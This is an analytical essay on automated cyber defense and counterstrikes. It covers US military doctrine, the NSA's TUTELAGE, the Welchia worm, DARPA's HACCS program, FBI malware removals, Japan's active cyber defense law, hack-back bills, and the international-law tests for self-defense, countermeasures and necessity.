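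CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes broadening the definition of a weapon to include software that selects and engages targets. The directive would then cover any military software agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. The paper is about software that directs drones and doesn't discuss network defense. Its test would probably cover software that can open a substation's breakers but not software that blocks a login, which seems a sensible place to draw the line.

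Software that only blocks a login or disconnects its owner's laptop doesn't use force, so it needs no exception from rules about force. Safety engineers have long dealt with this kind of automatic protection. For example, carbon dioxide systems that put out engine-room fires can suffocate anyone inside, so safety rules generally require an alarm and a delay before the gas flows. People can decide whether such systems are acceptable without comparing them with Aegis.

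Scharre offers a test that works for such systems as well as for weapons. He defines "damage potential" as the damage a failing system could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the task, the surroundings and the time until correction, so a self-driving car is less hazardous on a closed track than on a crowded street. A rough version for automatic isolation would be

damage potential = machines affected × loss per machine per minute × minutes until correction

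Suppose software wrongly isolates 20 office laptops, each isolated laptop costs $1 a minute, and an analyst needs 90 minutes to release them all. The damage potential is $1,800. Wrongly isolating one laboratory system that costs $2,000 a minute does $30,000 of damage in 15 minutes. An owner willing to risk $10,000 per mistake could let the software isolate the laptops on its own, but the laboratory system only if someone could reverse the step within five minutes. Both actions belong in the same column of the table, so a rule based on the type of action would treat them alike.

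Safety engineering also has gaps. Standards for industrial safety systems set targets for how often a system may fail to act when needed, for example no more than once in 100 emergencies. They cover unnecessary shutdowns less thoroughly, because stopping a plant usually makes it safe, but disconnecting a hospital's network doesn't make the hospital safe. The calculations also mostly treat failure as random, while an attacker chooses when to strike. The point-defense conditions on recognizing the target and testing against an enemy cover these two gaps, so they are worth keeping as a checklist even where no weapon is involved.

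Liability could give vendors and owners a reason to set the limits carefully. After the CrowdStrike outage, Delta Air Lines sued the company over losses it put at $500 million, and in 2025 a Georgia judge let much of the case go ahead. But vendors' contracts often cap what a customer can recover, and a patient or passenger usually has no contract with the vendor. New EU rules treat software as a product and let people claim compensation if a defect injures them. The rules are due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026, but companies can't use them to recover lost business. A claimant still has to trace the harm to the software, and the Düsseldorf case shows how difficult that can be even after a known attack.

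Liability does little to limit automated defense on a military network. US service members generally can't sue the government for injuries suffered in the course of their service. If an automated response cut a field hospital off from the network, the only limits on it would be those set beforehand by a commander or in Pentagon rules.

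## When does automated defense reach into other networks?

The edge of the defender's own network sounds like a clear line between defense and counterstrike, but some actions a defender takes at home do harm elsewhere, and some actions on a stranger's computer help its owner. At least four tests can separate defense from offense:

- Location: whose computer does the action touch?
- Consent: did the owner of that computer agree?
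- Effect: what happens, and to whom?
- Purpose: is the action meant to stop an attack, or to punish, spy or gain an advantage?

Isolating an employee's laptop passes all four, and breaking into a competitor's server to steal its designs fails all four. These five actions are harder to place:

| Action | Computer touched | Owner's consent | Effect | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping traffic that others depend on | The defender's | Yes | Strangers lose service | Defense |
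| Redirecting a botnet's traffic | Often none of the infected ones | No | Infected machines lose their controller | Defense |
| Planting a tracking file that an intruder steals | The defender's, then the thief's | From the defender only | Reveals where someone opened the file | Defense or investigation |
| Deleting malware from a stranger's router | The stranger's | No | Usually good for the owner | Defense |
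| Disabling the attacker's server | The attacker's or another victim's | No | Damage | Depends on the timing |

An internet provider can stop a flood of traffic by blocking the addresses it comes from. But mobile networks often put thousands of customers behind one address, so blocking one infected phone may cut them all off. Although the provider acts only within its own network, as in ordinary defense, those customers experience the block much like an attack.

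Redirecting a botnet's traffic usually means taking over the domain name that infected machines look up to find their controller. In May 2017, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered an unclaimed domain he found in the WannaCry ransomware. Each copy of WannaCry checked that domain and stopped if it got an answer, so the outbreak collapsed. Hutchins had changed what infected machines did all over the world without entering anyone's computer. Earlier, in June 2014, a US court gave Microsoft control of domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose free addresses criminals were using. Microsoft meant to filter out the criminals, but a technical error also cut off legitimate users, millions of them according to No-IP.

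A tracking file might be a fake contract with a link to an image on the defender's server. When a thief steals the file and opens it, the thief's software fetches the image, which reveals the thief's internet address to the defender. The defender never enters the thief's machine, but a program there has done something its user didn't ask for. If the file also sent back a list of the thief's documents, it would be hard to distinguish from spyware.

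The tests conflict most over deleting malware from a stranger's router, which looks like offense by location and consent but defense by effect and purpose. When the target is the attacker's server, the purpose can depend on timing. Disabling the server during a flood may stop the flood, but the same command a week later only punishes someone.

Location and consent are the most useful tests for software because a list of permitted machines can enforce both. Purpose is the least useful, since software can't check why someone gave it an order, and almost anyone who strikes back can claim to be defending themselves. A list still wouldn't stop the provider from cutting off its neighbors' phones, so automated defense also needs a limit on its effects outside the permitted machines.

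### What the US military can do on a standing order

US military doctrine uses all four tests, at different stages. The 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, the joint doctrine for cyberspace operations, classifies a mission as offensive or defensive by the objective of whoever orders it, not by what the operators do. It then divides defensive missions by location and consent.

Internal defensive measures take place inside the defended network and include isolating compromised machines, rerouting traffic and restoring systems. Response actions take place outside that network, "without the permission of the owner of the affected system", and normally abroad.

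A standing order covers internal measures on the Pentagon's own networks, such as isolating a laptop, so the people who run a network can start defending it at once. A response action, like an offensive mission, needs a separate military order, with careful attention to its scope, objectives and rules of engagement.

The doctrine doesn't name one official who must sign. An order can come from below the White House, but only within authority the President has delegated. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Congress affirmed in a law for fiscal year 2012 that the Pentagon may conduct offensive cyber operations "upon direction by the President". Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2020 that a 2018 presidential memorandum allowed the President to delegate defined powers to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations.

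The limits on a defensive action depend on its effects, both inside and outside the defended network. A military organization may generally defend its own network, but not in ways that would compromise operations on networks outside its responsibility. The Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command (DCDC) now has to coordinate actions with wider consequences, and it directs internal measures across 45 areas of the Pentagon's network. *JP 3-12* describes the usual defensive action outside the defended network as non-destructive. Such an action interferes with the malicious activity rather than the machine behind it, and ends when the threat does. But some response actions may cause physical damage and amount to a use of force.

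Hillebrand and Ault (2023) cite a newer edition, from December 2022, in *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Primer*, so some details may have changed.

Automatic isolation fits easily under a standing order because both rely on permission that someone gave before the attack, although the 2018 division isn't about automation. Response actions are "episodic", and the doctrine calls attribution crucial for actions outside the defended network other than authorized self-defense. Software that struck back by itself would need an order broad enough to cover targets that nobody had yet identified. The NATO group that designed an agent for drones avoided this problem. According to *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future Army* (2018), that agent may take destructive action only on the computer where it resides.

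### TUTELAGE and MonsterMind

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built a system called TUTELAGE to protect the Pentagon's networks where they meet the internet. Its workings are public because the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked a set of top-secret slides from 2011, the NSA's *TUTELAGE* (2015), and Der Spiegel released them.

The NSA spied on foreign hackers to learn what tools they were preparing, then wrote responses before the attacks arrived. Its TUTELAGE system could block traffic, slow it down, send it to a safe server or replace its contents. In one illustration, it changes the command "attack" to "sleep" in transit, which deceives the attacker without entering their computer. By February 2011, the system had 794 responses in place against 28 categories of threat.

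The slides include cases with different amounts of human involvement. When the activist group Anonymous flooded Pentagon addresses, TUTELAGE automatically blocked any address that sent enough packets containing a phrase used by the group's flooding tool. In a phishing campaign one December, analysts found two domains that the malware contacted, and asked US Cyber Command for permission to block them. Finding the domains, getting approval and blocking them took less than three hours. A week later, they got a third domain approved and blocked in under 20 minutes.

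In 2009, the NSA prepared a response for another attack, so people had made the important decision about a year before the software acted on it. The response worked in October 2010, when hackers sent a booby-trapped document to four people, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

All of this happened at the boundary of the Pentagon's networks, but a group of slides headed "future capabilities" describes a plan for TUTELAGE to alert QUANTUM, a set of NSA tools for hacking targets by injecting data into their internet traffic. The stated aim was "offensive action in adversary space". Another slide describes future QUANTUM operations at "net-speed". The slides are evidence that the NSA planned to connect detection to attack, but they don't establish whether it built the connection or whether a person would have approved each use.

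The evidence for MonsterMind is much weaker. Snowden described it to Wired in August 2014, and no document about it appears to have become public. According to the passage quoted in Schneier's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014), MonsterMind would look for the beginnings of a foreign cyberattack, automatically block it from entering the country, and then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement". Reuters' *Cyber war program 'MonsterMind' could ignite accidental conflicts, warns Edward Snowden* (2014) described it as still in development.

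Snowden objected that MonsterMind could hit innocent countries through which attackers route their traffic, which is a risk of any counterstrike. The TUTELAGE slides make his account more plausible because they show the NSA working to link a defensive sensor to offensive tools. But they don't confirm his alarming claim that MonsterMind would strike back with no person involved.

### A worm that installed patches

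On 11 August 2003, a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch in July, but many organizations hadn't finished installing it. A week after Blaster appeared, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which used the same flaw to get into computers and then tried to repair them.

Welchia deleted the Blaster worm, downloaded Microsoft's patch, installed it and restarted the computer, according to InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*. It also sent out pings, short messages that check whether a computer is there, to find other machines to enter. Welchia was supposed to protect networks, but thousands of infected machines pinging at once overloaded them.

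Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services nearly stopped on 50,000 computers in the Navy and Marine Corps' shared network. The Navy had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognized that worm, but no update for Welchia was available until it had infected thousands of machines. Captain Chris Christopher, a Navy official, called the result "an unintentional denial-of-service attack" in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003). The Department of Veterans Affairs had also coped with Blaster, but its network couldn't handle Welchia.

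When Welchia arrived, the Navy had had Microsoft's patch for a month and was about to install it. It had been testing the patch first because faulty patches had caused trouble before. Christopher said afterward that he would have moved faster if he had known what was coming. Welchia's author had decided for every owner that testing wasn't necessary.

A person chose to release Welchia, and the worm did everything else automatically. It passes the purpose test, if its author really meant to help, and fails the other three. The computer scientist Weaver (2003) wrote in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* that the Navy's outage should have been the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea of defensive worms. Poor engineering caused part of the damage, and a worm that sent fewer pings would have caused less congestion, but the owners still would have had no choice about the patch or the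 restart.

### DARPA's plan to clean up botnets

DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017) invited researchers to build software agents that could enter infected networks and disable the botnet malware inside. The owners would not have to take part or even know about the infection. DARPA argued that most botnet machines are in neutral networks and that contacting their owners one by one takes too long.

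The system was to work in four steps:

1. Find infected networks by their traffic, and work out which devices and software they contain.
2. Write an exploit for a known flaw in one of those devices.
3. Use the exploit to insert an agent, which moves through the network toward the infected machines.
4. Disable the malware, or cut off its communications, and then shut the agent down.

The machines in the 2016 contest had written exploits automatically, and *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (Keromytis, 2017) lists cyber reasoning systems among the advances that made the program possible. Angelos Keromytis, who ran the program, also named Welchia as an example of earlier attempts that were "unreliable and unsafe".

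DARPA wanted researchers to cover 80% of the world's internet addresses with 95% accuracy, and have 1,000 working exploits, by the end of the third phase. They were also to verify 95% of the agents' code, along with the rules that limited where an agent could go and when it had to stop. Mathematical verification can show that an agent follows its rules, but it can't show that those rules suit a network nobody has mapped.

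If 95% accuracy means that one network in 20 is misidentified, a campaign against 100,000 networks would misidentify 5,000. DARPA evidently expected some errors, because it wanted agents to leave cleanly if they found no botnet, but by then they would already have broken into an innocent person's network.

People would write the rules beforehand and presumably decide when to start a campaign. The agents would then choose their own route and act without an operator. One questioner asked whether the agents could enter critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid, and Keromytis said the rules of operation would determine that. Another asked whether true cyber defense required authority for offensive operations. Keromytis said that doctrine, operational authority and the legal framework were outside the program's technical scope, and that the technology would go to partners with the legal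 authority to use it.

This left the hardest question to whoever received the software. Under *JP 3-12*, a military team that used the software to stop an ongoing or imminent attack on a network it was defending would probably be carrying out a response action, which needs its own order. A good safety record wouldn't change that, because the agents act on other people's machines without permission.

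Defense One (2018) reported that DARPA gave the security company Packet Forensics a $1.2 million contract for the program in August 2018. The work was still under way in July 2020, according to Janes (2020). DARPA doesn't appear to have published a final result, so there is no public evidence of whether the agents met their targets or whether anyone has used them on a real botnet.

### How the FBI removes malware with a judge's approval

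The FBI has been removing malware from strangers' computers for years, with more human decisions than HACCS envisaged.

The U.S. government's first big operation of this kind targeted Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. In April 2011, a federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the servers that controlled the botnet. When an infected computer in the United States checked in for orders, the new server automatically told the malware to stop running. This did not delete the malware, which started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to repeat the command. The FBI removed Coreflood only from machines whose owners had agreed in writing.

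In March 2021, Microsoft disclosed that hackers were breaking into servers running its Exchange email software. Many had left behind web shells, small programs that let an outsider control a server through a web page. On 9 April, a judge in Houston approved a warrant for the FBI to copy and delete web shells on hundreds of US servers. Agents identified the web shells and prepared the commands in advance, then sent the commands through the web shells themselves. The FBI didn't search for other malware or patch the servers. This left the original flaw open but avoided the risk that a bad patch would break a company's email. The FBI acted without asking the servers' owners and tried to notify them afterward.

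The operation against Qakbot in August 2023 was more automatic. Qakbot had infected more than 700,000 computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which made each computer that checked in download an uninstaller. People built and tested the system and obtained court approval, but nobody approved the removals one at a time.

The Justice Department obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 for an operation against PlugX, a spying tool that Chinese state-backed hackers used. French police and the security company Sekoia had discovered that the malware could delete itself on command. The FBI tested the command for side effects and then used it on about 4,258 US computers.

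In December 2023, the FBI had also deleted malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers that Chinese hackers were using to hide their attacks. It first tested its commands on the same models of router. It also blocked the routers from contacting the botnet. Owners could undo the block by restarting their routers, but a restart without further protection left a router open to reinfection.

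These operations fail the location and consent tests as clearly as Welchia does. A judge's approval isn't the owner's consent, but it lets someone outside the FBI decide what the agents may touch and for how long. The commands also didn't spread from machine to machine. Since December 2016, federal court rules have allowed a single judge to approve remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts, so the FBI doesn't need a separate judge for each district with an infected router.

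The warrants also weaken the argument that only autonomous agents can deal with botnets. The Exchange warrant came more than five weeks after Microsoft's disclosure, and hundreds of web shells were still there to delete. PlugX had been on some computers for years. Court approval is too slow for a flood that lasts half a minute, but a defender can filter the flood on its own network and seek court approval to act against the botnet afterward.

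US warrants have a geographic limit, however. Keromytis noted that most botnet machines are outside US jurisdiction, and a judge in Houston has no general power over a router in Brazil. Acting on a machine abroad raises sovereignty questions under international law unless the other country cooperates.

### Japan's active cyber defense law

Japan has created a legal way to act on other networks without a criminal warrant. According to Onodera, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, its parliament approved the Cyber Response Capabilities Enhancement Act and an act amending related laws on 16 May 2025. Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) reports that the cabinet decided on 17 March 2026 to begin operations on 1 October. The laws allow the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to delete harmful programs from servers they suspect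 attackers are using. They can act once they see signs of a serious attack, without waiting for damage.

The police normally act first. The prime minister can order the military to join in against an especially sophisticated and organized foreign attack. An independent oversight committee must normally approve an operation beforehand, but if there is no time, officials can act without its approval and report afterward. They must also consult the foreign minister before they act on a server abroad.

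That emergency clause is the closest thing in these cases to the point-defense exception. It waives advance review when an attack is too fast for it, but an official must still decide to act. The clause does not authorize software to choose a server and delete files by itself. An agency could automate the technical steps after an official has decided, much as the FBI did with Qakbot. How often officials invoke the clause will matter, since in an emergency they can easily claim there was no time for review.

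The law also expands surveillance by letting the same committee approve government access to communications data without the telecommunications company's consent, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025). Jiji Press reports concern that peacetime monitoring could violate the constitutional secrecy of communications. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law* gave a timetable of a year and a half for the power to neutralize servers and two and a half years for the use of communications data. Japan may therefore be able to act on attackers' servers a year before it has the full system for finding them. Until then, it will have to rely more on other sources, such as allies and security companies.

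These operations are defensive in purpose but take place in other networks, so even their name depends on which of the two one goes by. Japan's government calls them "active cyber defense". *Japan's October Cyber Offensive* (2026), from The Daily Perspective, a news site that has since closed, calls them offensive.

### Can a private company strike back?

In the United States, a company that breaks into its attacker's computer is generally committing a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits unauthorized access to computers and makes no exception for self-defense. Many other countries have similar laws, partly because the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to criminalize intentional unauthorized access.

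Companies have more freedom on their own networks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorized them to take defensive measures there, and on other networks with the owner's written consent. It excluded any measure that destroyed, substantially harmed or gave unauthorized access to somebody else's system, even if the purpose was defensive. The law expired in September 2025, and Congress then revived it with short extensions.

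Some members of Congress have wanted to go further. Representative Tom Graves proposed the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither version became law. The bill would have protected companies from prosecution for using tracking files, and for entering an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt an ongoing attack. It would not have allowed them to destroy data on other people's computers. The 2019 version also required a company to notify the FBI and wait for an acknowledgment before acting, which would have made an instant automatic counterstrike impossible unless the FBI automated its replies.

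Supporters of such bills argue that the police can't investigate every intrusion, and that a company under attack may know more about it than anyone else. But the company sees only its own side of the attack, so it may not know whether the server it wants to disable belongs to a hospital or is under FBI surveillance. A large security company could probably check for some of these dangers, while a small business that bought an automatic hack-back product would have to trust the vendor.

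A more recent bill, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in August 2025, would have the government choose who may strike. It would let the President issue letters of marque against foreign cybercriminals. These licenses once allowed private ships to capture enemy vessels. Holders would have to post a security bond. As of early December 2026, the bill hasn't become law, and it will expire with the current Congress in January unless both chambers pass it first.

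The Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 also promises incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. That could mean sharing intelligence, working under government contract or shutting down criminals' accounts on a company's own platform, none of which requires a private right to hack back. The strategy can't change the 1986 law, so a company that wants to take over a botnet's domains still has to go to court first, as Microsoft did with No-IP.

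## Could an automatic counterstrike be lawful and safe?

A state that enters or disrupts a computer in another country may be breaking international law. It can try to justify the act as self-defense, a countermeasure or a necessity. It can also choose retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful response that needs no such justification. Each of the three justifications has conditions that the state must check before acting, and software that strikes back within seconds would have to check them by itself.

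Suppose an intruder is opening circuit breakers at a power company, and 200,000 customers have lost electricity. The commands come from a hospital's server in a neutral country. The intruder works for a third country's intelligence service and broke into the server a month ago, but the company knows neither fact. Defensive software that the national cyber agency installed at the company could block the server's address within a second. It could also use a known flaw to shut down the server, which holds patients' medication records.

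Blocking the address is easy to justify because the effects stay on the state's own territory. Shutting down the server is much harder to justify, and these justifications are available only to states, not to power companies.

### Is entering the server already a violation?

Governments disagree about whether entering a foreign computer breaks any rule. In 2018, Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that sovereignty is a fundamental principle but that no specific rule forbids interfering with another state's networks without its consent. In Britain's view, a cyber operation is unlawful if it amounts to a use of force or a prohibited intervention, which means coercing a state over something it has the right to decide for itself. The agency isn't trying to coerce the hospital's government, so Britain would probably consider shutting down the server lawful unless the consequences were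 serious enough to count as force.

Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, argues that sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyber operation can violate. France, the Netherlands, Austria, the Czech Republic and Switzerland had taken that position by then, as had NATO's doctrine for cyber operations, with a British reservation. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study by legal experts that Schmitt edited, takes the same position. Support for this view has since grown. The African Union, which has 55 member states, declared in 2024 that any unauthorized access by a state to computer systems on foreign territory is unlawful.

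Even governments that accept the rule disagree about what violates it. Haataja reads the French and Iranian positions as treating any unauthorized entry as a violation, whereas New Zealand doesn't count every intrusion as one. Most agree that physical damage or harm to people counts. Intent makes no difference, so the state would still have violated the neutral country's sovereignty if the software entered the hospital's server only to trace the intruder and crashed it by accident.

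A programmer can't resolve this dispute, only choose which view to build in. Software that follows the British view might enter a French computer without justification, which France would call a violation. Anyone who wants most countries to consider the software's actions lawful has to assume the strict rule and look for a justification.

### Self-defense

Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defense if an armed attack occurs. The International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. Stroppa's paper *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, from the Sant'Anna School in Pisa and NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn, explains that a cyber operation would qualify if it killed people or destroyed a lot of property, but not if it destroyed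 a single smartphone.

The blackout falls in between. Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain have tied the term "armed attack" to injury, death or physical damage. France would include a failure of critical infrastructure with significant consequences. The United States claims a right of self-defense against any illegal use of force, however small. When Stroppa wrote, no state or international organization had publicly called a cyber operation an armed attack.

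If the blackout qualifies, the response must still be necessary, proportionate and immediate. Force is necessary only if milder means have failed or would be expected to fail. It is proportionate if it is no greater than needed to end the attack, and immediate if it comes during the attack or soon afterward. In the example, the agency has no claim to self-defense if blocking the hospital's address stops the breakers from opening.

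The neutral country is another obstacle, because it didn't attack anyone. Some governments accept the use of force on the territory of a state that is "unable or unwilling" to stop an attack coming from there, and others don't. But the agency can hardly know whether the hospital's government is unwilling to help without asking.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state uses to make another state stop a wrongful act or repair the damage. Unlike self-defense, it doesn't require an armed attack, so it could cover many more cyber incidents. But on the usual view, it must not involve force. It must also be proportionate to the injury, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. It must not be a punishment, so the agency would have to stop once the attacking state had complied.

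The injured state must first establish that another state is responsible, which takes three findings. The agency can identify the machine, the hospital's server, in seconds. Identifying the person who carried out the attack may take weeks. The agency must then show that this person belongs to an organ of the other state or acted under that state's instructions, direction or control. Deeks's *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures* reports that Ney, the Pentagon lawyer, also said in 2020 that if the department can't establish state responsibility in the time it has to respond, it can't use countermeasures. That condition alone rules out most instant counterstrikes.

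Identifying the attacking state quickly would not help the agency much, because a countermeasure excuses a breach only toward the responsible state. The agency could disrupt a government website in the attacking country, even one unrelated to the blackout, since Schmitt notes that a countermeasure need not target the computers behind the attack. It could not use the same justification for striking the hospital's server, but automatic hack-back software would strike that server because the commands come from it. An exception applies if the neutral country has failed in its duty to stop harmful operations from its territory, but that duty generally depends on the country knowing about them.

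The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the standard articles on state responsibility, also says the injured state must first call on the wrongdoer to stop, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. But the state may take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights, such as freezing assets before the wrongdoer can withdraw them. Britain, France and the Netherlands have all said that states may sometimes skip the warning in cyberspace, and Deeks thinks this exception could become the norm. One reason to skip it, according to Schmitt, is that if the defense depends on a flaw in the wrongdoer's system that nobody else knows about, a warning gives the wrongdoer time to protect the system.

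Stroppa reads the urgent exception more strictly, as waiving the announcement and the offer to negotiate but not the demand to stop. Software could send that demand a second before it struck, but nobody could comply in that time, and the software would have to identify which government to address.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity fits the relayed attack better. A state can plead necessity when an essential interest faces grave and imminent peril, without having to show who caused the peril or that anyone acted unlawfully. Schmitt points out that necessity can even excuse breaching an obligation owed to a country that bears no responsibility, such as the hospital's.

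Necessity also requires that the act be the only way to protect the interest and that it not seriously impair an essential interest of the other country. A state can't rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation. Electricity supply is plausibly an essential interest, though Schmitt adds that an attack on vital infrastructure doesn't always put the interest itself in grave danger. For example, a ten-minute blackout on a mild afternoon might not put it in grave danger.

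The "only way" condition is probably the hardest to meet. Shutting down the hospital's server is unnecessary if blocking its address stops the commands, and if blocking fails because the intruder switches to another relay, a shutdown fails for the same reason. A counterstrike helps mainly when blocking on the company's own network comes too late, as when a flood fills its internet connection before the traffic reaches its filter. Even then, the internet provider can often filter the flood further upstream.

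The software would also have to judge what the neutral country stands to lose. One hospital may not be an essential interest of a state, but a server that handles records for every hospital in a region might be. France insists that invoking necessity is a political decision to be made case by case, and Stroppa takes this as a reason not to leave that decision to software. Whether necessity ever permits force is also unsettled.

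### Retorsion

A state can use retorsion without making a finding about the attacker because retorsion breaks no obligation. Governments often respond to cyberattacks by expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions, and Albania broke off relations with Iran in 2022 after an attack on its government systems. On a network, a state can send warnings to foreign operatives, watch them in a honeypot, slow their operations or refuse traffic from another country.

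Stroppa thinks software could carry out such measures without a person if states are careful. Most of her examples are ordinary defense on the state's own network. In the most ambitious one, software gains access to the adversary's network but does nothing there until officials decide how to use it. Under the strict view of sovereignty, unauthorized entry alone is a violation, so it can't be retorsion. In the power company's case, the software would also be inside a hospital's server rather than an adversary's.

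### Questions for the software

The table turns the conditions for the three justifications into questions.

| Question | Self-defense | Countermeasure | Necessity | Can software answer in seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm serious enough? | Armed attack | Breach of an obligation to the injured state | Grave, imminent peril to an essential interest | It can count customers without power, but the classification is a legal and political judgment |
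| Who is responsible? | A state; some governments also accept a non-state group | A state | Nobody has to know | The machine, usually; the state, seldom |
| Would something milder work? | Force only if milder means won't do | A reversible act where possible | Only if there is no other way | It can test blocking, but not diplomacy |
| Is the response too strong? | No more than ends the attack | In proportion to the injury | No serious harm to another state's essential interests | Only if it knows what the target does |
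| Does anyone need a warning? | No | Yes, with an exception for urgent cases | No | It can send one if it knows where |
| When must it stop? | When the attack is over | When the wrongdoer complies | When the peril is over | It can see traffic stop, but not whether a state has made amends |

Haataja works through a similar list for an imaginary system called Chaos, which protects one state's networks and strikes back at another's. He thinks programmers could code some thresholds from technical data, while others depend on politics and strategy. If Chaos finds dormant malware in a power grid during a diplomatic crisis, for example, it would have to use relations between the two countries to estimate how likely an attack is. Even if its estimate were correct, it could usually just delete the malware, so force wouldn't be necessary.

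Stroppa goes further and argues that qualitative judgments can't be encoded in a program at all. That looks out of date, since language models now routinely weigh qualitative evidence. But even a better model would lack information that isn't in the power company's logs, such as what spies have learned about the intruder, or whether the neutral country would disconnect the server if someone called. Some of the questions also require a decision, not just more facts. A government deciding whether a blackout was an armed attack is partly choosing whether to claim a right to use force, so a sensor can't detect the answer beforehand.

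### Can a state do the checking in advance?

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, makes the best case for automatic responses. In an all-out attack on a power grid, he argues, waiting even minutes could leave the victim helpless. If the law required an investigation first, states that attack without warning would gain a lasting advantage. He would therefore let a state do some of the checking in advance. It could test which kinds of attack its firewalls and milder responses can't stop, and set its software to respond with force only to those. He doesn't want this for every incident. For example, officials who find malicious emails aimed at a power plant's engineers have time to warn the staff and search the network.

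Margulies would also give the victim some leeway, known as a "margin of appreciation", in judging proportionality. He relies on a 1978 arbitration about air travel. France had stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and the United States threatened to stop all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal decided that the threat was not clearly disproportionate and that proportionality can be judged only approximately. Margulies infers that a response may go modestly beyond the original injury, because a state that had to match it exactly would do too little for fear of exceeding it.

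In return for this leeway, the state would have to take four kinds of precaution where feasible:

- Reconnaissance: it maps likely adversaries' networks beforehand, if necessary by espionage.
- Coordination: it has several models or sensors check one another. Margulies contrasts this with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which one faulty sensor could push the plane's nose down.
- Repairs: it helps to fix collateral damage, for example by sending a patch to a third country.
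- Review: its planners regularly examine how the software has performed.

For cases outside armed conflict, Margulies partly presents these duties as where the law is heading rather than as existing law. He also accepts that they won't always ensure proportionality.

His approach works best when the attack comes straight from a government network that the victim already knows well. He imagines a state that has planted software in a rival's network beforehand. The software detects the rival launching an attack, so it can attribute the attack correctly and respond on the same scale. But entering that network is a violation under the strict view of sovereignty, and the rival may find the software first. To the rival, the discovery would look much like Haataja's scenario of dormant malware in a crisis, and the rival would be right to suspect that the software was built to attack.

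A counterstrike on the hospital's server would fail Margulies's own test, because no agency can map every hospital in every neutral country. He says that if a state can't do the reconnaissance and isn't reasonably sure of avoiding excessive harm, using the software anyway is a reason to infer that the state broke the rule of proportionality. The agency could restore the server within an hour, but a patient might already have received the wrong drug, and Margulies agrees that harm a patch can't undo still counts.

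Margulies, Haataja and Stroppa disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Stroppa calls the use of autonomous systems under all three justifications "highly problematic", but she is judging the technology of about 2023 and wants people to keep some control rather than a permanent ban. Haataja finds no new legal issues in principle. He considers an automatic hack-back lawful if the system can make the complex legal and factual assessments correctly, and he recommends limits such as software that erases itself after a set time. Margulies's approach is mostly to make those assessments before the attack. This helps with proportionality against a known opponent, but not with a relay nobody has seen before, which attackers have good reason to use.

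### Who decided to strike?

A counterstrike can comply with international law and still bypass the people at home who are supposed to decide on the use of force. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, worries that autonomous systems could bring a country close to war before its legislature knows anything has happened. Under France's constitution, for example, the government must inform the National Assembly of an armed intervention within three days and needs its approval to continue beyond four months, but two automatic systems could finish an exchange before the government had informed the Assembly.

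Lawmakers may also not know that such software exists, or may not understand it. Deeks notes that the US Congress struggled for months to see the classified policy on approving offensive cyber operations. She also expects autonomy to shift power within governments, from foreign and justice ministries toward defense ministries. This could matter in the power company's case, because a system under the defense ministry would strike without input from a diplomat, who might know whom to call in the neutral country.

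Deeks wants legislatures to hire more technical experts and consider legal limits on these systems. She also wants civilian lawyers and policymakers to help write the rules for using them. Writing rules in advance could even improve accountability in one respect, since a parliament can debate them for months rather than the few hours it has in an emergency. But if a government published the exact conditions for a counterstrike, attackers could exploit them, so parliament would probably have to debate them in a closed committee.

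### Wrong targets and false trails

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Pentagon computers. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California with help from a young hacker in Israel. An automatic counterstrike against the apparent source of the traffic would have hit a company in a friendly country, and one based on the officials' suspicions would have hit Iraq.

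Attackers can also plant false evidence. A wiper disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and a hidden fingerprint in its code perfectly matched earlier North Korean malware. Kaspersky researchers took about a month to show that the fingerprint was forged. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Software that compared fingerprints would have attributed the attack to North Korea with great confidence. Margulies's use of several methods might have caught the forgery, but only if one of them happened to check for it.

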